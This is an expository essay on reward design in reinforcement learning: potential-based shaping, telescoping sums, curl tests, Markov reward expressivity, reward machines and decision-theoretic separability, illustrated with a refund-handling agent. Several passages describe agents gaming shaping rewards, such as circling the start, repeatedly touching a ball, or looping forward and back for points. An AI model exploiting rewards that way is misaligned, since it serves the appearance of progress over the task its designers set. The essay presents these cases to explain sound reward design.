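We can put a run from *s*₀ to *s* in front of a run from *s* to another state *s*′. The combined run goes from *s*₀ to *s*′, so it is worth φ(*s*′). Its first part is worth φ(*s*), so the second part, from *s* to *s*′, is worth φ(*s*′) − φ(*s*).

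This construction assumes that the agent can reach every state from *s*₀. To see why that matters, suppose an agent can start in either S or T and go directly to either P or Q:

| Start | Worth of going to P | Worth of going to Q |
|---|---|---|
| S | 3 | 2 |
| T | 1 | 5 |

These four runs trivially satisfy the rule that runs with the same start and end are equally good, because no two of them share both. But no potential function fits them, since φ(P) would have to be 1 higher than φ(Q) for the runs from S and 4 lower for the runs from T. If some earlier state led to both S and T, there would be two routes to P and two to Q, and the rule would exclude these numbers. Assuming a common earlier state is fairly safe in customer service, because the opening of the conversation can usually serve as the reference state.

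### A four-state example

Suppose an agent can travel from A to D through either B or C. In the first version below, both routes earn 5 points. The second version changes only the reward for the step from C to D.

| | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| A to B | 3 | 3 |
| B to D | 2 | 2 |
| A to C | 1 | 1 |
| C to D | 4 | 1 |
| Total through B | 5 | 5 |
| Total through C | 5 | 2 |

In the first version, every reward is the difference in potential between two states, with potentials of 0 for A, 3 for B, 1 for C and 5 for D. The step from C to D, for example, has a reward of 5 − 1 = 4. The two routes give their rewards at different times, but the total depends only on where the agent starts and stops.

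The second version has no potential function, because if φ(A) = 0, φ(D) would have to be 5 by the route through B and 2 by the route through C. The reward is still additive, with each step earning a fixed number of points regardless of what came before, but reaching D through B earns 3 points more than reaching it through C.

The agent can still forget which route it took, because the 3-point difference applies equally to every option it has left, as the 5-point penalty did after an unchecked refund. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh prove more generally, including for rewards with multipliers, that at least one optimal policy ignores the past if the current state contains everything that helps predict the future and the utilities of unending runs converge to a limit. Whether people are rationally required to choose this way is a separate dispute.

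Many familiar objectives are like the second version. A designer who wants an agent to finish quickly might subtract 1 point per step, so a run that takes a detour scores less than a direct run to the same state. As with the swimmers, the end state alone determines the score if it includes the elapsed time.

### Rewarding progress without rewarding loops

Reinforcement learning researchers already used potential functions for another purpose, to speed up training. An agent rewarded only at the goal may wander for a long time before it reaches it and learns anything. Designers therefore add smaller rewards for apparent progress, a practice called reward shaping. But the agent may learn to collect those rewards and never finish the task.

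In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (1998), Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm describe training a program to ride a bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for driving towards the goal but didn't penalise it for driving away, and it circled the starting point at a radius of 20 to 50 metres. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) describe a similar risk for a robot footballer. If it earns points for getting the ball, it can earn more by touching the ball repeatedly than by scoring.

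In the lecture *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, Klassen (2016) reduces the bicycle problem to a row of four positions with a goal at the end. The agent loses 1 point for every move and earns 100 for reaching the goal. Suppose the designer adds 3 points for each move towards the goal. A move forward now earns 2 points and a move back still loses 1, so the agent gains 1 point each time it goes forward and back. By repeating this long enough, it can earn more than the 100 points for reaching the goal.

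The solution comes from the paper on which Klassen was lecturing, by Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*. They give every state a potential and add γφ(*s*′) − φ(*s*) to the reward for moving from *s* to *s*′. Without discounting, γ is 1 and the added reward is just the rise in potential. Over a run of three steps, the additions come to

(φ₁ − φ₀) + (φ₂ − φ₁) + (φ₃ − φ₂) = φ₃ − φ₀.

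Each potential in the middle appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so they all cancel. Mathematicians call this a telescoping sum. If the agent goes round a loop, the first and last potentials are the same, so the additions total zero.

In Klassen's example, the four positions have potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9. A move forward still earns 2 points, but a move back now loses 4, which is 3 points of potential plus the usual 1 point. Going forward and back loses 2 points in total, as it did before the designer added anything.

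This suggests testing whether the rewards around every loop add up to zero. The Brown University slides present this test as the intuition behind the undiscounted case. If the agent can always get back to where it came from, passing the test guarantees a potential function, because any two routes between the same states can be completed into loops with the same return journey. But the test can miss differences between routes when some steps are irreversible. The second version of the four-state example passes because the agent can never return to A, so there are no loops to check. If we add a step from D back to A with a reward of −5, the loop through B totals 0 but the loop through C totals −3, so the example fails the test.

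Ng and colleagues also prove a converse, that if nothing is known about how actions lead to new states, any added reward that isn't a difference of potentials could make a worse policy look optimal. Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave (2022), in *Calculus on MDPs*, show that this often remains true when designers know more, for instance that an agent in a grid world can only move to neighbouring squares. Potential-based rewards are still the only additions that are always safe in that case, as long as the agent might have separate actions for reaching different neighbours.

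More recent training methods don't always have this guarantee. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) studies reward functions written by language models and notes that they need not be differences of potentials. Giving a bonus only once for each milestone prevents the agent from collecting it repeatedly, but can still change which run is best, and a bonus at every step may favour runs in which the agent delays finishing. *TACO* (2026) does use a difference of potentials to train tool-using agents, but applies it to whole runs and then normalises the scores within groups of runs. This departs from the theorem's assumptions, so the paper treats the theorem as an argument for the design and not as a guarantee about the trained agent. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) points out that the classical result also assumes a fixed potential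 function, whereas many current systems revise their guidance as the agent learns.

### What happens at the end of a run

The φ(end) term remains after the sum telescopes, and this can change the agent's goal. In *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, Grześ (2017) gives an example in which an agent chooses between two end states. The first earns no reward but has a potential of 1,000, while the second earns 100 and has a potential of 10. The starting potential is 0. With γ = 0.9, the shaped reward is 900 for the first and 109 for the second, so the agent learns to choose the first even though its unshaped reward is 0.

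Grześ fixes this by setting the potential to zero wherever a run stops, even if it only ran out of time. The shaping rewards then add up to −φ(start) for every run, so they can't favour one run over another. *Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026) applies the same condition to potentials that depend on the whole history so far, and also requires the shaping reward to use the same discount factor as the return.

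So φ(end) − φ(start) can serve as an *objective*, in which case it ranks end states by their potentials. But if it is only a temporary aid to training, it should not change the objective, so every run has to end with the same potential.

This also means shaping can't make an agent value a duty for its own sake. Suppose the shop gives 1 point for the correct refund, doesn't discount, and adds a potential that rises by 2 when the agent verifies the customer. The agent gains 2 points for the check but loses them when the conversation ends and the potential returns to zero. Runs A and B both finish with 1 point. The bonus might help the agent discover the check during training. But if the shop wants run A to be worth more, it has to change the objective, for example by deducting 5 points for an unchecked refund.

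With discounting, the length of the route also matters. The potentials in between still cancel, but the additions now total γⁿφ(end) − φ(start) after *n* steps. If γ is 0.9, the start has a potential of 0 and the end has a potential of 10, a two-step run collects 0.81 × 10 = 8.1 and a three-step run collects 0.729 × 10 = 7.29. Jenner and colleagues therefore compare finite runs only if they have the same start, end and number of steps.

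With discounting, an agent gains nothing overall by going round a loop, even when the additions along the loop come to more than zero. If an agent leaves a state with a potential of −10 and returns two steps later, the additions total −8.1 + 10 = 1.9. But in an unending run from that state, the additions always total 10, provided the potentials stay within some limit. An agent that goes round the loop before continuing collects 1.9 from the loop and then 10 from the rest of the run, but the 10 arrives two steps later and is worth only 8.1, so the total is still 10.

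### The curl test

The word "potential" comes from physics. A hiker gains the same potential energy climbing a hill by a steep path as by a gentle one, because gravity is a conservative force. Jenner and colleagues make the analogy between physics and rewards exact. They treat states as points on a graph and define the gradient of a potential function φ as the shaping reward γφ(*s*′) − φ(*s*). The discounted sum of rewards in a run then corresponds to the work a force does along a path.

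In physics, the curl of a force field measures how much it pushes things around in small circles, and a conservative field has zero curl. For rewards, Jenner and colleagues define curl on a "diamond", a pair of two-step routes with the same start and end. The curl is the discounted return of one route minus that of the other. If it isn't zero, the rewards can't come from a potential function.

The four-state example is a single diamond. In its second version, with γ = 0.9, the route through B returns 3 + 0.9 × 2 = 4.8 and the route through C returns 1 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.9, so the curl is 2.9. The first version also has a nonzero curl. Its routes return 4.8 through B and 4.6 through C, a difference of 0.2, because the route through C gives most of its reward on the second step, where it is discounted. To get a curl of zero with the same potentials, the rewards must include the discount factor,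 which makes them 2.7 and 1.5 through B and 0.9 and 3.5 through C. Both routes then return 4.05.

Jenner and colleagues also show how to measure the part of a reward that no potential function can explain. On a finite graph, every reward function splits in exactly one way into a gradient and a remainder whose flows into and out of each state balance, after allowing for discounting. For the second version of the example, without discounting and with every state and step weighted equally, the split is as follows:

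| Step | Reward | Gradient part | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| A to B | 3 | 2.25 | 0.75 |
| B to D | 2 | 1.25 | 0.75 |
| A to C | 1 | 1.75 | −0.75 |
| C to D | 1 | 1.75 | −0.75 |

The gradient part gives each route 3.5 points. The remainder adds 1.5 points to the route through B and subtracts 1.5 from the route through C, which accounts for the whole 3-point difference between them.

Checking diamonds is much easier than comparing every pair of runs, but it isn't always enough. Jenner and colleagues prove that zero curl guarantees a potential function if any two steps out of the same state can be completed to form a diamond. Diamonds can then fill the area between two unending runs, and their discounted curls add up to the difference between the two returns. Without this condition, the graph can have holes. If two routes from A to D each take three steps and share no states in between,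 there may be no diamonds to check, so the curl test would miss it if one route earned 100 points more.

In the refund example, suppose the state records whether the agent has verified the customer and whether the customer has confirmed the refund. Verifying first and confirming first are then the two sides of a diamond. If the shop deducts a point for discussing an account with an unverified caller, the diamond has a non-zero curl, so the test detects that the order matters. But run A takes three steps to reach the refund and run B takes one, so no diamond compares them directly. Finding out whether the shop scores them differently requires adding up the rewards for each run.

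## Which objectives about the route can a reward function express?

Designers usually know which runs they prefer and need a reward function whose total rewards rank the runs that way. For some rankings, no Markov reward function can do this unless the state contains more of the history.

### Three ways to describe a task

In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021), Abel, Dabney and colleagues imagine a designer, Alice, who must convey a task to a learning agent, Bob, using only a Markov reward. Alice could describe the task by listing the acceptable policies, all of which should score higher than any other policy. She could also rank policies, for example as excellent, tolerable or dangerous, or rank runs, which are whole sequences of states and actions.

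Alice can express preferences about the route directly by ranking runs, since she can prefer one of two runs that end in the same state. She might want the agent to reach a goal safely within 30 steps or, failing that, to reach a subgoal within 20. Policies describe the route less directly, because one policy can produce many runs when chance is involved.

Abel and colleagues prove that each of these descriptions has cases that no Markov reward can capture. Their counterexample has two states and two actions, and the agent must use each action exactly once. Suppose the shop wants its agent to notify a customer about a refund once by email and once by text, in either order. The state shows only whether the agent is sending the first message or the second.

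| First message | Second message | Does the shop want this run? | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email | Text | Yes | *e*₁ + *t*₂ |
| Text | Email | Yes | *t*₁ + *e*₂ |
| Email | Email | No | *e*₁ + *e*₂ |
| Text | Text | No | *t*₁ + *t*₂ |

Here *e*₁ is the reward for sending the first message by email, *t*₂ is the reward for sending the second by text, and so on. For email-then-text to beat two emails, *t*₂ must be greater than *e*₂. For text-then-email to beat two texts, *e*₂ must be greater than *t*₂. They can't both be true, so no rewards produce the ranking. Discounting doesn't help, since it shrinks *e*₂ and *t*₂ by the same factor.

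The shop's ranking breaks the memorylessness axiom because the best second message depends on the first, which the state doesn't record. Bowling and colleagues attribute this failure to a violation of their own axiom about discounting.

Whether a reward function can express an objective also depends on exactly what the objective demands. Suppose, in a milder version of the task, the shop objects only to a run of two texts. A reward of 1 for each email and 0 for each text gives the other three runs totals of 2, 1 and 1, all above the 0 for two texts. But if the shop also wants those three runs to be equally good, email and text must get the same reward at each step, which makes two texts just as good as the rest.

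### Finding the rewards when they exist

Each comparison between two runs is an inequality in the unknown rewards, as in the example. Abel and colleagues pass all the inequalities to a linear program, a standard method for finding numbers that satisfy many such inequalities at once. The program either finds suitable rewards or shows that none exist.

The method also works for policies. Each policy determines the expected number of times the agent takes each action in each state, with later occasions discounted. The policy's value is the sum of the rewards weighted by these numbers, so comparing two policies again gives a linear inequality. For a list of acceptable policies, it is enough to compare them with the unacceptable policies that differ from one of them in a single state.

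If the designer can choose any numbers as rewards, the method runs in polynomial time, which computer scientists usually consider efficient. If the rewards must come from a few fixed values, such as 0 and 1, the problem can become NP-hard, which means that no efficient method is likely to exist.

But Alice still has to write the task down. The program takes her comparisons as input, and a detailed ranking of long runs could contain an astronomical number of them. She also needs to know the environment, since Abel and colleagues show that a task can have a suitable reward function in each of several environments even when no single reward function works in all of them.

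To see how often a matching reward exists, they drew 200 random lists of acceptable policies for each setting they tried, mostly in environments with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some lists had no matching reward. The share with a matching reward fell as the policies on a list became less alike. Failures therefore occur outside specially constructed puzzles too. But a random list of policies is unlike most tasks a person would set, so the experiment doesn't show how often real designers will run into the problem.

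### Several goals at once

*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) studies three families of practical tasks. Skalse and Abate require the reward to rank *all* policies correctly, not just put the right one first. Training on a complex task rarely finds the best policy, so the reward also has to rank the imperfect policies that training might produce. If only the top policy mattered, the question would be easy, because any policy that always takes the same action in the same state is optimal under some Markov reward.

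The first family has several objectives, each with its own reward. Skalse and Abate prove that a single Markov reward can replace these rewards only if the overall ranking is equivalent to ranking by a weighted sum of them. The shop's 5-point penalty creates such a sum by setting a fixed exchange rate between helping customers and skipping checks. An agent that skipped one check to help six more customers would gain six points and lose five.

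A shop might instead want the checks to take absolute priority, so that helpfulness only breaks ties. Except in trivial cases, no weighted sum fully reproduces this priority, however large the penalty for skipping a check. A penalty of 101 points would stop the agent from deliberately skipping a check to gain 100. But suppose a faster lookup tool silently fails to run the check 1% of the time and saves enough time to earn 2 extra points. The expected penalty is only 1.01 points, so the agent would use the tool. In a finite environment, a large enough penalty makes the best policy follow the rule whenever that is possible, but the reward would still misrank some of the other policies.

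Limits on averages cause a similar problem. Suppose the shop accepts unchecked refunds in at most 10% of conversations:

| Policy | Unchecked refunds | Average points | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0% | 5 | Yes |
| Y | 20% | 10 | No |
| X, with the system down half the time | 0% | 2.5 | Yes |
| Y, with the system down half the time | 10% | 5 | Yes |

The shop prefers X to Y because Y exceeds the limit. But if the refund system is down for half of all conversations, and the agent earns nothing in those, Y falls within the limit and scores more than X. Adding the same 50% chance of an outage to both options reverses the preference, which violates the independence axiom. Bowling and colleagues use an example with this structure to show that constrained objectives can fall outside expected utility theory.

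Giving the state more memory can't fix this. Even if rewards could depend on the entire history, a policy with a 50% chance of an outage would be worth the average of its results with and without one. That chance would therefore halve the difference between X and Y but couldn't reverse it. A rule that applies to every run, such as "no refund without a check", is easier to express as a reward, provided the shop accepts a finite penalty for breaking it.

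### When the total so far matters

The second family of objectives in Skalse and Abate's study involves risk. Most people would rather have $900,000 for certain than a 50% chance of $2,000,000, although the gamble pays more on average. Economists model this caution by applying a concave function to the total, so that each extra dollar adds less utility than the one before.

Suppose a run is worth the square root of its total points, and an agent must choose between 4 points for certain and an even chance of 10 points or nothing. With no points so far, the safe option is worth 2 and the gamble about 1.58. With 100 points already, the safe option is worth about 10.20 and the gamble about 10.24. The agent should therefore take the safe option in the first case and gamble in the second, even if everything else about its situation is the same.

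Skalse and Abate prove that a designer cannot build the caution into the rewards by finding new ones whose total always equals the square root of the old total. The proof assumes that the discount factor is at least 0.5, as it nearly always is in practice, and that the rewards have to work for every conceivable sequence of states and actions. New rewards that rank all the runs in the same order as the old ones can only rescale the totals or shift them by a constant, and neither change makes an agent more cautious.

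The requirement to cover every conceivable sequence matters. In a tree-shaped environment, only one route leads to each state, so the state identifies the whole history, including the points earned, and the designer can transform the total in any way. But this requires detailed knowledge of the environment, and the new rewards may produce different behaviour in other environments.

### What happened and what could have happened

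The third family consists of what Skalse and Abate call modal tasks, which depend on what is possible as well as on what occurs. Their example is the instruction that an agent should always be able to return to its starting state, even if it never does.

Skalse and Abate show that, in any one environment, some ordinary reward function ranks policies in the same way as a given modal task. But no single reward function does this in every environment, unless the task doesn't actually depend on what is possible. For example, a shop might instruct its agent not to make payments that can't be recalled. If the shop's bank can recall card refunds but not transfers, the designer can penalise transfers. If the bank later stops recalling card refunds, the same instruction also rules out card refunds, but the reward function still penalises only transfers.

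A modal instruction, such as to keep away from any state that could quickly lead to an unsafe one, may be more robust when a designer trains an agent in a simulation and then uses it in the real world. An agent that has learned only to avoid unsafe states may pass very close to them. The modal instruction would leave a margin for error if the simulation understated the danger.

What an agent would have done in other circumstances also matters when we judge a single run. The transcript of Run B shows that the agent gave a refund without an identity check. The further complaint that it would have paid an impostor is about a run that never took place. Another agent might also have skipped the check for this customer but would have stopped if the name had looked suspicious. The two agents could produce the same transcript, and any reward computed from that transcript would be the same for both.

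*Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) raises a general difficulty with preferences over runs. If an agent risked entering a dangerous region but didn't enter it, we could judge the run by what happened or by the quality of the decision. Judging the decision requires an assumption about how the agent would have behaved if it had entered the region.

Abel and colleagues give another counterexample, in which two policies differ only in a state that the agent never reaches. No Markov reward can rank one above the other, because they always produce the same runs. Bowling and colleagues don't regard this as a defect, since they compare policies only by their runs. That is reasonable if the environment never changes. But if the unreached state is a conversation with an impostor, the shop has good reason to care about the difference, and would have to test the agents on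 simulated impostors to find it.

### Work and play

An agent can also need memory when its objective combines simpler ones. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (Pitis, 2023) describes an agent that chooses between work and play at every step. Play is worth 0.5 and has a discount factor of 0.5, since the agent cares mostly about playing today. Work is worth 0.3 and has a discount factor of 0.9. Each objective is an ordinary Markov reward, and a run is worth the sum of the two returns.

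| Step | Play, valued from the start | Work, valued from the start |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.27 |
| 3 | 0.125 | 0.243 |

Play is worth more than work at the first step but less at every later step, so the best plan is to play once and then work forever. This plan is worth 3.20, compared with 3.18 for playing twice before working and 3.00 for always working.

However, the environment has only one state, so the agent faces the same situation at the second step as at the first. If it reevaluates its options, it again compares 0.5 for play with 0.3 for work, so it plays again and still intends to start work at the next step. This repeats at every step. An agent that always plays gets a total of 1.00, a third of what it would get by always working.

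The objective is also path-dependent. Playing for one step and then working forever is worth 3.20, but working for one step, playing for one and then working forever is worth 2.98, even though the agent plays only once in each run and never leaves the one state.

Pitis proves that the problem is general. If the objectives can have different discount factors, no Markov way of combining them meets three requirements: the combined preferences must satisfy the usual axioms for gambles, two plans that are equally good on every separate objective must be equally good overall, and the agent must rank tomorrow's plans the same way today as it will tomorrow. The same difficulty could arise for a household robot that serves two people, one more patient than the other.

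In Pitis's remedy, the agent remembers a weight for each objective. Each weight starts at 1, and after each step the agent multiplies it by that objective's discount factor. At the second step, play therefore has a weight of 0.5 and work a weight of 0.9. The agent compares 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 for play with 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27 for work and starts to work, as planned.

In this example, the agent only needs to know how many steps have passed, although Pitis describes it as having to remember that it has already played. The weights depend only on the number of steps, so an agent that mistakenly worked first should still work at the second step. Its past actions would matter if the discount factors varied with them, which Pitis's theory also allows.

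Under this remedy, the agent's initial preferences govern everything it does later. Pitis has reservations, because preferences can change and an agent needn't be bound for ever by its earliest ones. One suggested compromise is to let the influence of old weights fade gradually. In the example, limiting the commitment loses little, because playing once and then working for 30 steps is already worth more than working for ever, whatever the agent does afterwards.

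### Adding memory to the state

Bowling and colleagues point out that rewards can express any preferences over runs that satisfy the four von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms, provided that the rewards may depend on the whole history. The reward at each step is the change in the utility of the run so far. Storing these rewards may require a lot of memory, because a table could need a separate entry for each of the 10²⁰ ways to choose among ten actions over 20 steps.

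Most objectives need far less than the full history:

| Objective | What the state has to add |
|---|---|
| One email and one text | Which channel the agent used first |
| Checks before a refund | Which checks the agent has completed, in order |
| Square root of the total points | The total so far |
| Work and play | The number of steps so far |

Designers could add these facts by hand, but it is often hard to work out which ones are needed. Bacchus and colleagues therefore let the designer state the rewarded behaviour in temporal logic, which adds terms such as "always", "eventually" and "previously" to ordinary logic. Their algorithm then builds the larger set of states automatically. In this logic, the shop's rule would be roughly "whenever the agent issues a refund, the customer has previously confirmed it, and the agent verified the customer before that".

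In *The syntax and semantics of goals*, Abel and Ho (2026) survey ways to represent goals and class temporal logic as more expressive than Markov reward. They note that it still works with dynamic programming, which calculates a state's value from the values of the states that can follow it. But the most common version, linear temporal logic, describes only what happens along a run, so, as Skalse and Abate point out, it can't state that the agent must remain able to go back.

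Software can translate a temporal-logic formula into a finite automaton, which has a fixed number of internal states and moves between them as events occur. A reward machine is an automaton that also outputs rewards. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) describes reward machines as keeping just enough memory for standard training methods to work.

The shop's rule needs only three internal states, which we can call Start, Verified and Ready:

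| Machine state | Agent verifies the customer | Customer confirms | Agent issues the refund |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Move to Verified | Stay | −4 points |
| Verified | Stay | Move to Ready | −4 points |
| Ready | Stay | Stay | 1 point |

Verifying and confirming earn no points. In run A, the machine moves from Start to Verified to Ready, and the refund earns 1 point. In run B, the machine is still in Start when the agent issues the refund, so the score is −4. If the agent hasn't identified the person who confirms, the machine stays in Start, because an impostor could also confirm a refund.

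A combined state pairs the environment's state with the machine's state. If the environment has 1,000 states and the machine has three, there are at most 3,000 combined states. *Expressive Temporal Specifications for Reward Monitoring* (2025) proves that, for objectives encoded this way, an agent that sees the combined state can act optimally without any other memory.

Three machine states are enough for the penalty, because the machine applies it at the moment of the refund. They would not always be enough if the shop also rewarded the agent for reporting an unchecked refund to a supervisor. If the agent refunded first and ran the checks afterwards, the machine would reach Ready, just as in run A, and its state would no longer show whether there was anything to report. The machine would need a fourth state, which it enters after an unchecked refund and never leaves.

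Machines can become large when many rules apply at once. Ten separate rules with three states each have 3¹⁰ = 59,049 combinations. Combining these with the same environment gives about 59 million states, although many may be impossible to reach. Individual rules tend to be manageable. According to *Learning Rational Strategies for Temporal Objectives in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), objectives in practice are often simple enough for existing tools to build their automata in milliseconds.

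### Training with a machine

A designer can train an agent on the combined states by giving it a fixed reward when the machine reaches a state that marks the task as complete, and no reward otherwise. *Model-Free Reinforcement Learning for Symbolic Automata-encoded Objectives* (Balakrishnan, Jakšić and colleagues, 2022) shows that the expected return is then the fixed reward multiplied by the chance of completing the task. The policy with the highest expected return is therefore the one most likely to satisfy the specification.

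The agent may have to take many correct steps before it receives any reward, so learning can be very slow. *LANTERN* (2026), which presents a method that combines automata with language models, describes an alternative in which the agent also receives a reward whenever the machine moves to a new state. Such rewards can change which policy is best, for the same reasons as other rewards for progress. Balakrishnan and colleagues avoid this with a potential function on the combined states, which estimates how far the agent is from completing the task. They tested the method on reaching a goal, visiting places repeatedly and completing tasks in order, and found that the agent learned considerably faster than with their baseline rewards.

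Ordinary reward machines also give the same reward whenever the same events occur. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* illustrates this limit with a mining task. A machine might assign 1 point for gold and 1.1 for platinum, but no ordinary machine can reproduce rewards that vary at random. The paper generalises the machines to represent noisy rewards. A shop that scored its agent by customer ratings would need something similar, since two customers may rate identical service differently.

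### What memory can't provide

A reward machine tracks only the parts of a history that someone has specified or a learning method has discovered. *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, an earlier paper by Pitis, gives a test for whether two histories can share a state. They must end in the same state of the environment, and the agent must rank all its future plans the same way after both. In the refund example, two histories that differ only in small talk can share a state, but two that differ in whether there was an identity check can't.

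The test is precise, but applying it requires knowing the preferences the designer is trying to express. It can also produce infinitely many groups, even when the environment has finitely many states. For instance, if an agent's attitude to risk depends on its exact total so far, every possible total may need its own state.

Language models may make the first step easier, because designers could describe their rules in ordinary language. *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* (2025) notes that some natural-language objectives can already be translated systematically into automata. But a faithful translation includes only what is in the description, so if the shop's instructions omit the rule that confirmation must come after verification, the automaton will omit it too.

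The machine also depends on detecting the relevant events correctly. Software can easily detect that a robot has entered a particular square in a simulated grid. It is harder to determine whether "fine, whatever" in a conversation counts as explicit confirmation. If the software wrongly classifies this as a yes, the machine moves to Ready and stays there, so the agent receives the full reward for a refund the customer never clearly approved.

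The agent, too, has to observe the machine's state or be able to work it out. Bowling and colleagues allow for designers who observe more than their agents do. For example, if a fraud team checks identities in a separate system, the shop can score each refund correctly, but an agent that can't observe or work out whether the check has happened can't reliably follow the rule.

Limited experience also restricts which objectives an agent can reliably learn. In *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021) prove that a learning method can guarantee a nearly optimal policy, with high probability, after a limited amount of experience if a fixed number of steps settles whether a run satisfies the temporal-logic formula. No learning method can give this guarantee if the formula depends on an unlimited future.

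Suppose an agent must never issue an unchecked refund and can choose between two verification tools. One always works, but the other silently fails once in a million uses, and the agent doesn't know which is which. If the agent issues refunds forever, it will follow the rule with the reliable tool but is certain to break it eventually with the other. A thousand trials of each tool would almost certainly not show which one is reliable. More trials would help in this case, but for any fixed number of trials, the failure could be so rare that they would probably miss it.

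Over 20 uses, by contrast, the faulty tool has only about a 0.002% chance of failing, so choosing it by mistake hardly matters. *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable* (2023) extends the positive result to some objectives over unending runs. Roughly, an objective is continuous if a long enough opening stretch of any run determines the run's worth to whatever precision we choose. A discounted sum of bounded rewards is continuous because the distant future adds almost nothing to it. The rule "Never issue an unchecked refund" is not, since a single violation after a million correct refunds still breaks it. A shop that wants a guarantee can apply the rule to one conversation at a time, but the tiny risk in each conversation will add up over many.

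## Is it irrational to let the past affect a present choice?

An agent with a suitable memory can act on its history, but many decision theorists think a rational agent would often ignore that history. They accept a principle called separability, which *Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson, 2022) defines for decision trees, diagrams that branch wherever the agent makes a choice or a chance event occurs. Under separability, whether an option is rational at some point in the tree depends only on the parts of the tree the agent can still reach from there.

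Separability allows an agent to use what it knows about the past. A customer's failed identity checks, for example, are still evidence about who will receive the next refund. The history can also count as part of the outcome, because Gustafsson uses "outcome" for a description of everything the agent cares about. But if two situations offer the same prospects, Separability rules out treating them differently because of how the agent reached them.

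### What separability forbids

A pair of choices devised by the economist Maurice Allais shows the principle at work. A draw from 100 numbered tickets decides the prize:

| | Tickets 1–89 | Tickets 90–99 | Ticket 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First choice, safe | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| First choice, risky | $1 million | $5 million | $0 |
| Second choice, safer | $0 | $1 million | $1 million |
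| Second choice, riskier | $0 | $5 million | $0 |

Many people take the guaranteed million in the first choice and the riskier option in the second, where they will probably win nothing either way.

In *Instrumental Rationality Without Separability*, Thoma (2018) discusses a version with different timing. The agent first learns whether the ticket is between 1 and 89, and has a choice to make only if it is not. That choice is between $1 million for certain and a 10-in-11 chance of $5 million.

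That remaining choice is the same in both cases, which differ only in what the agent would have won with a ticket it now knows it doesn't have. If the agent cares only about money and strictly prefers one of the two options, it would violate separability by taking the million in one case and gambling in the other. Thoma imagines an agent called Frieda, who has the common preferences before the draw but takes the certain million whenever she reaches the choice. In the second case, she therefore ends up with the safer lottery, although she preferred the riskier one at the start.

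### Hammond's theorem

In 1988 the economist Peter Hammond proved that avoiding such conflicts in every tree leads to expected utility theory. Gul and Lantto (1990), in *Betweenness Satisfying Preferences and Dynamic Choice*, restate the result with two main conditions. The agent must ignore the past, so that it makes the same choice at a final decision whatever tree that decision belongs to. It must also keep to its plans, so that its choices across the tree produce the lottery it liked best at the start.

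Suppose an agent prefers X to Y in a straight choice, and now faces a decision tree where it has a 70% chance of reaching that choice and otherwise gets Z. If the agent ignores the past, it still picks X when it gets there. If it also keeps to its plans, it must have preferred "70% X, 30% Z" to "70% Y, 30% Z" at the start, as the independence axiom requires. If its preferences also form a consistent ranking and satisfy continuity, the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem shows that they can be represented by expected utilities. Hammond (2022), in *Prerationality as Avoiding Predictably Regrettable Consequences*, again connects independence with sound choices in decision trees.

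However, the theorem leaves room for path-dependent objectives. Hammond (1992), in *Consequentialist Decision Theory and Utilitarian Ethics*, treats each path through a tree as a history of relevant consequences, which a single consequence at the end of the path can summarise. Grilo (2026), in *Consequentialist Foundations for Expected Utility*, presents a summary of the 1988 paper. The AI model Claude Opus 5 wrote the summary, and Hammond endorsed it. According to this summary, anything that ought to affect a decision, including regret and sunk costs, has to be part of the consequences.

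A shop can therefore list "a refund after both checks" and "a refund after no checks" as different consequences, so its agent can satisfy Hammond's conditions and still care about the route. The conditions constrain choices only once someone has decided what counts as a consequence, so the earlier problem of how finely to divide outcomes remains.

In *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty*, Machina (1989) accepts that agents should keep to their plans but denies that they should ignore the past. Ignoring the past means extending the idea behind the independence axiom to branches that chance has already ruled out. People with Allais's preferences reject that idea, so Machina thinks Hammond's argument assumes the point in dispute.

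### Tossing a coin for a treat

In Machina's example, a mother has one treat that she can't divide between her two children, Abigail and Benjamin. She would be equally happy for either child to have it, but she would rather toss a coin than choose. This preference violates the independence axiom, which implies that a coin toss between two equally good prizes is as good as either prize.

The mother announces that Abigail gets the treat if the coin lands heads, and it does. Benjamin then asks for another toss. He can point out that his mother has the same three options as before, and that a minute ago she preferred tossing to giving Abigail the treat. If she ignores the first toss, she has to agree. She would have to agree again after every later toss, so neither child would ever get the treat. Instead she refuses and gives it to Abigail, which seems sensible.

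In Machina's view, Benjamin has already had his chance. A risk that someone has borne is "gone in the sense of having been consumed", but that doesn't make it irrelevant. Machina applies this to money as well as fairness. In the second Allais case, an agent that has already borne an 89% risk of winning nothing may let that risk affect how it views the remaining gamble and so carry out its original plan.

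Gustafsson replies that Machina describes the outcomes in too little detail. The mother evidently cares about fairness, so "Abigail gets the treat fairly" and "Abigail gets the treat unfairly" are different outcomes. Suppose a fair treat for either child is worth 10 to her and an unfair one 8. Before the toss, tossing is worth 10 and choosing a child herself is worth 8. After heads, giving Abigail the treat is worth 10, while another toss is worth 8 because it would overturn a fair result. The mother can refuse Benjamin another toss by comparing the outcomes still available to her, and her preferences fit expected utility theory when the outcomes are described this way.

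Both sides agree about what the mother should do but disagree about whether the first toss matters as part of her past or as part of the outcome. This makes little difference to anyone designing an agent, since the agent has to remember the toss either way.

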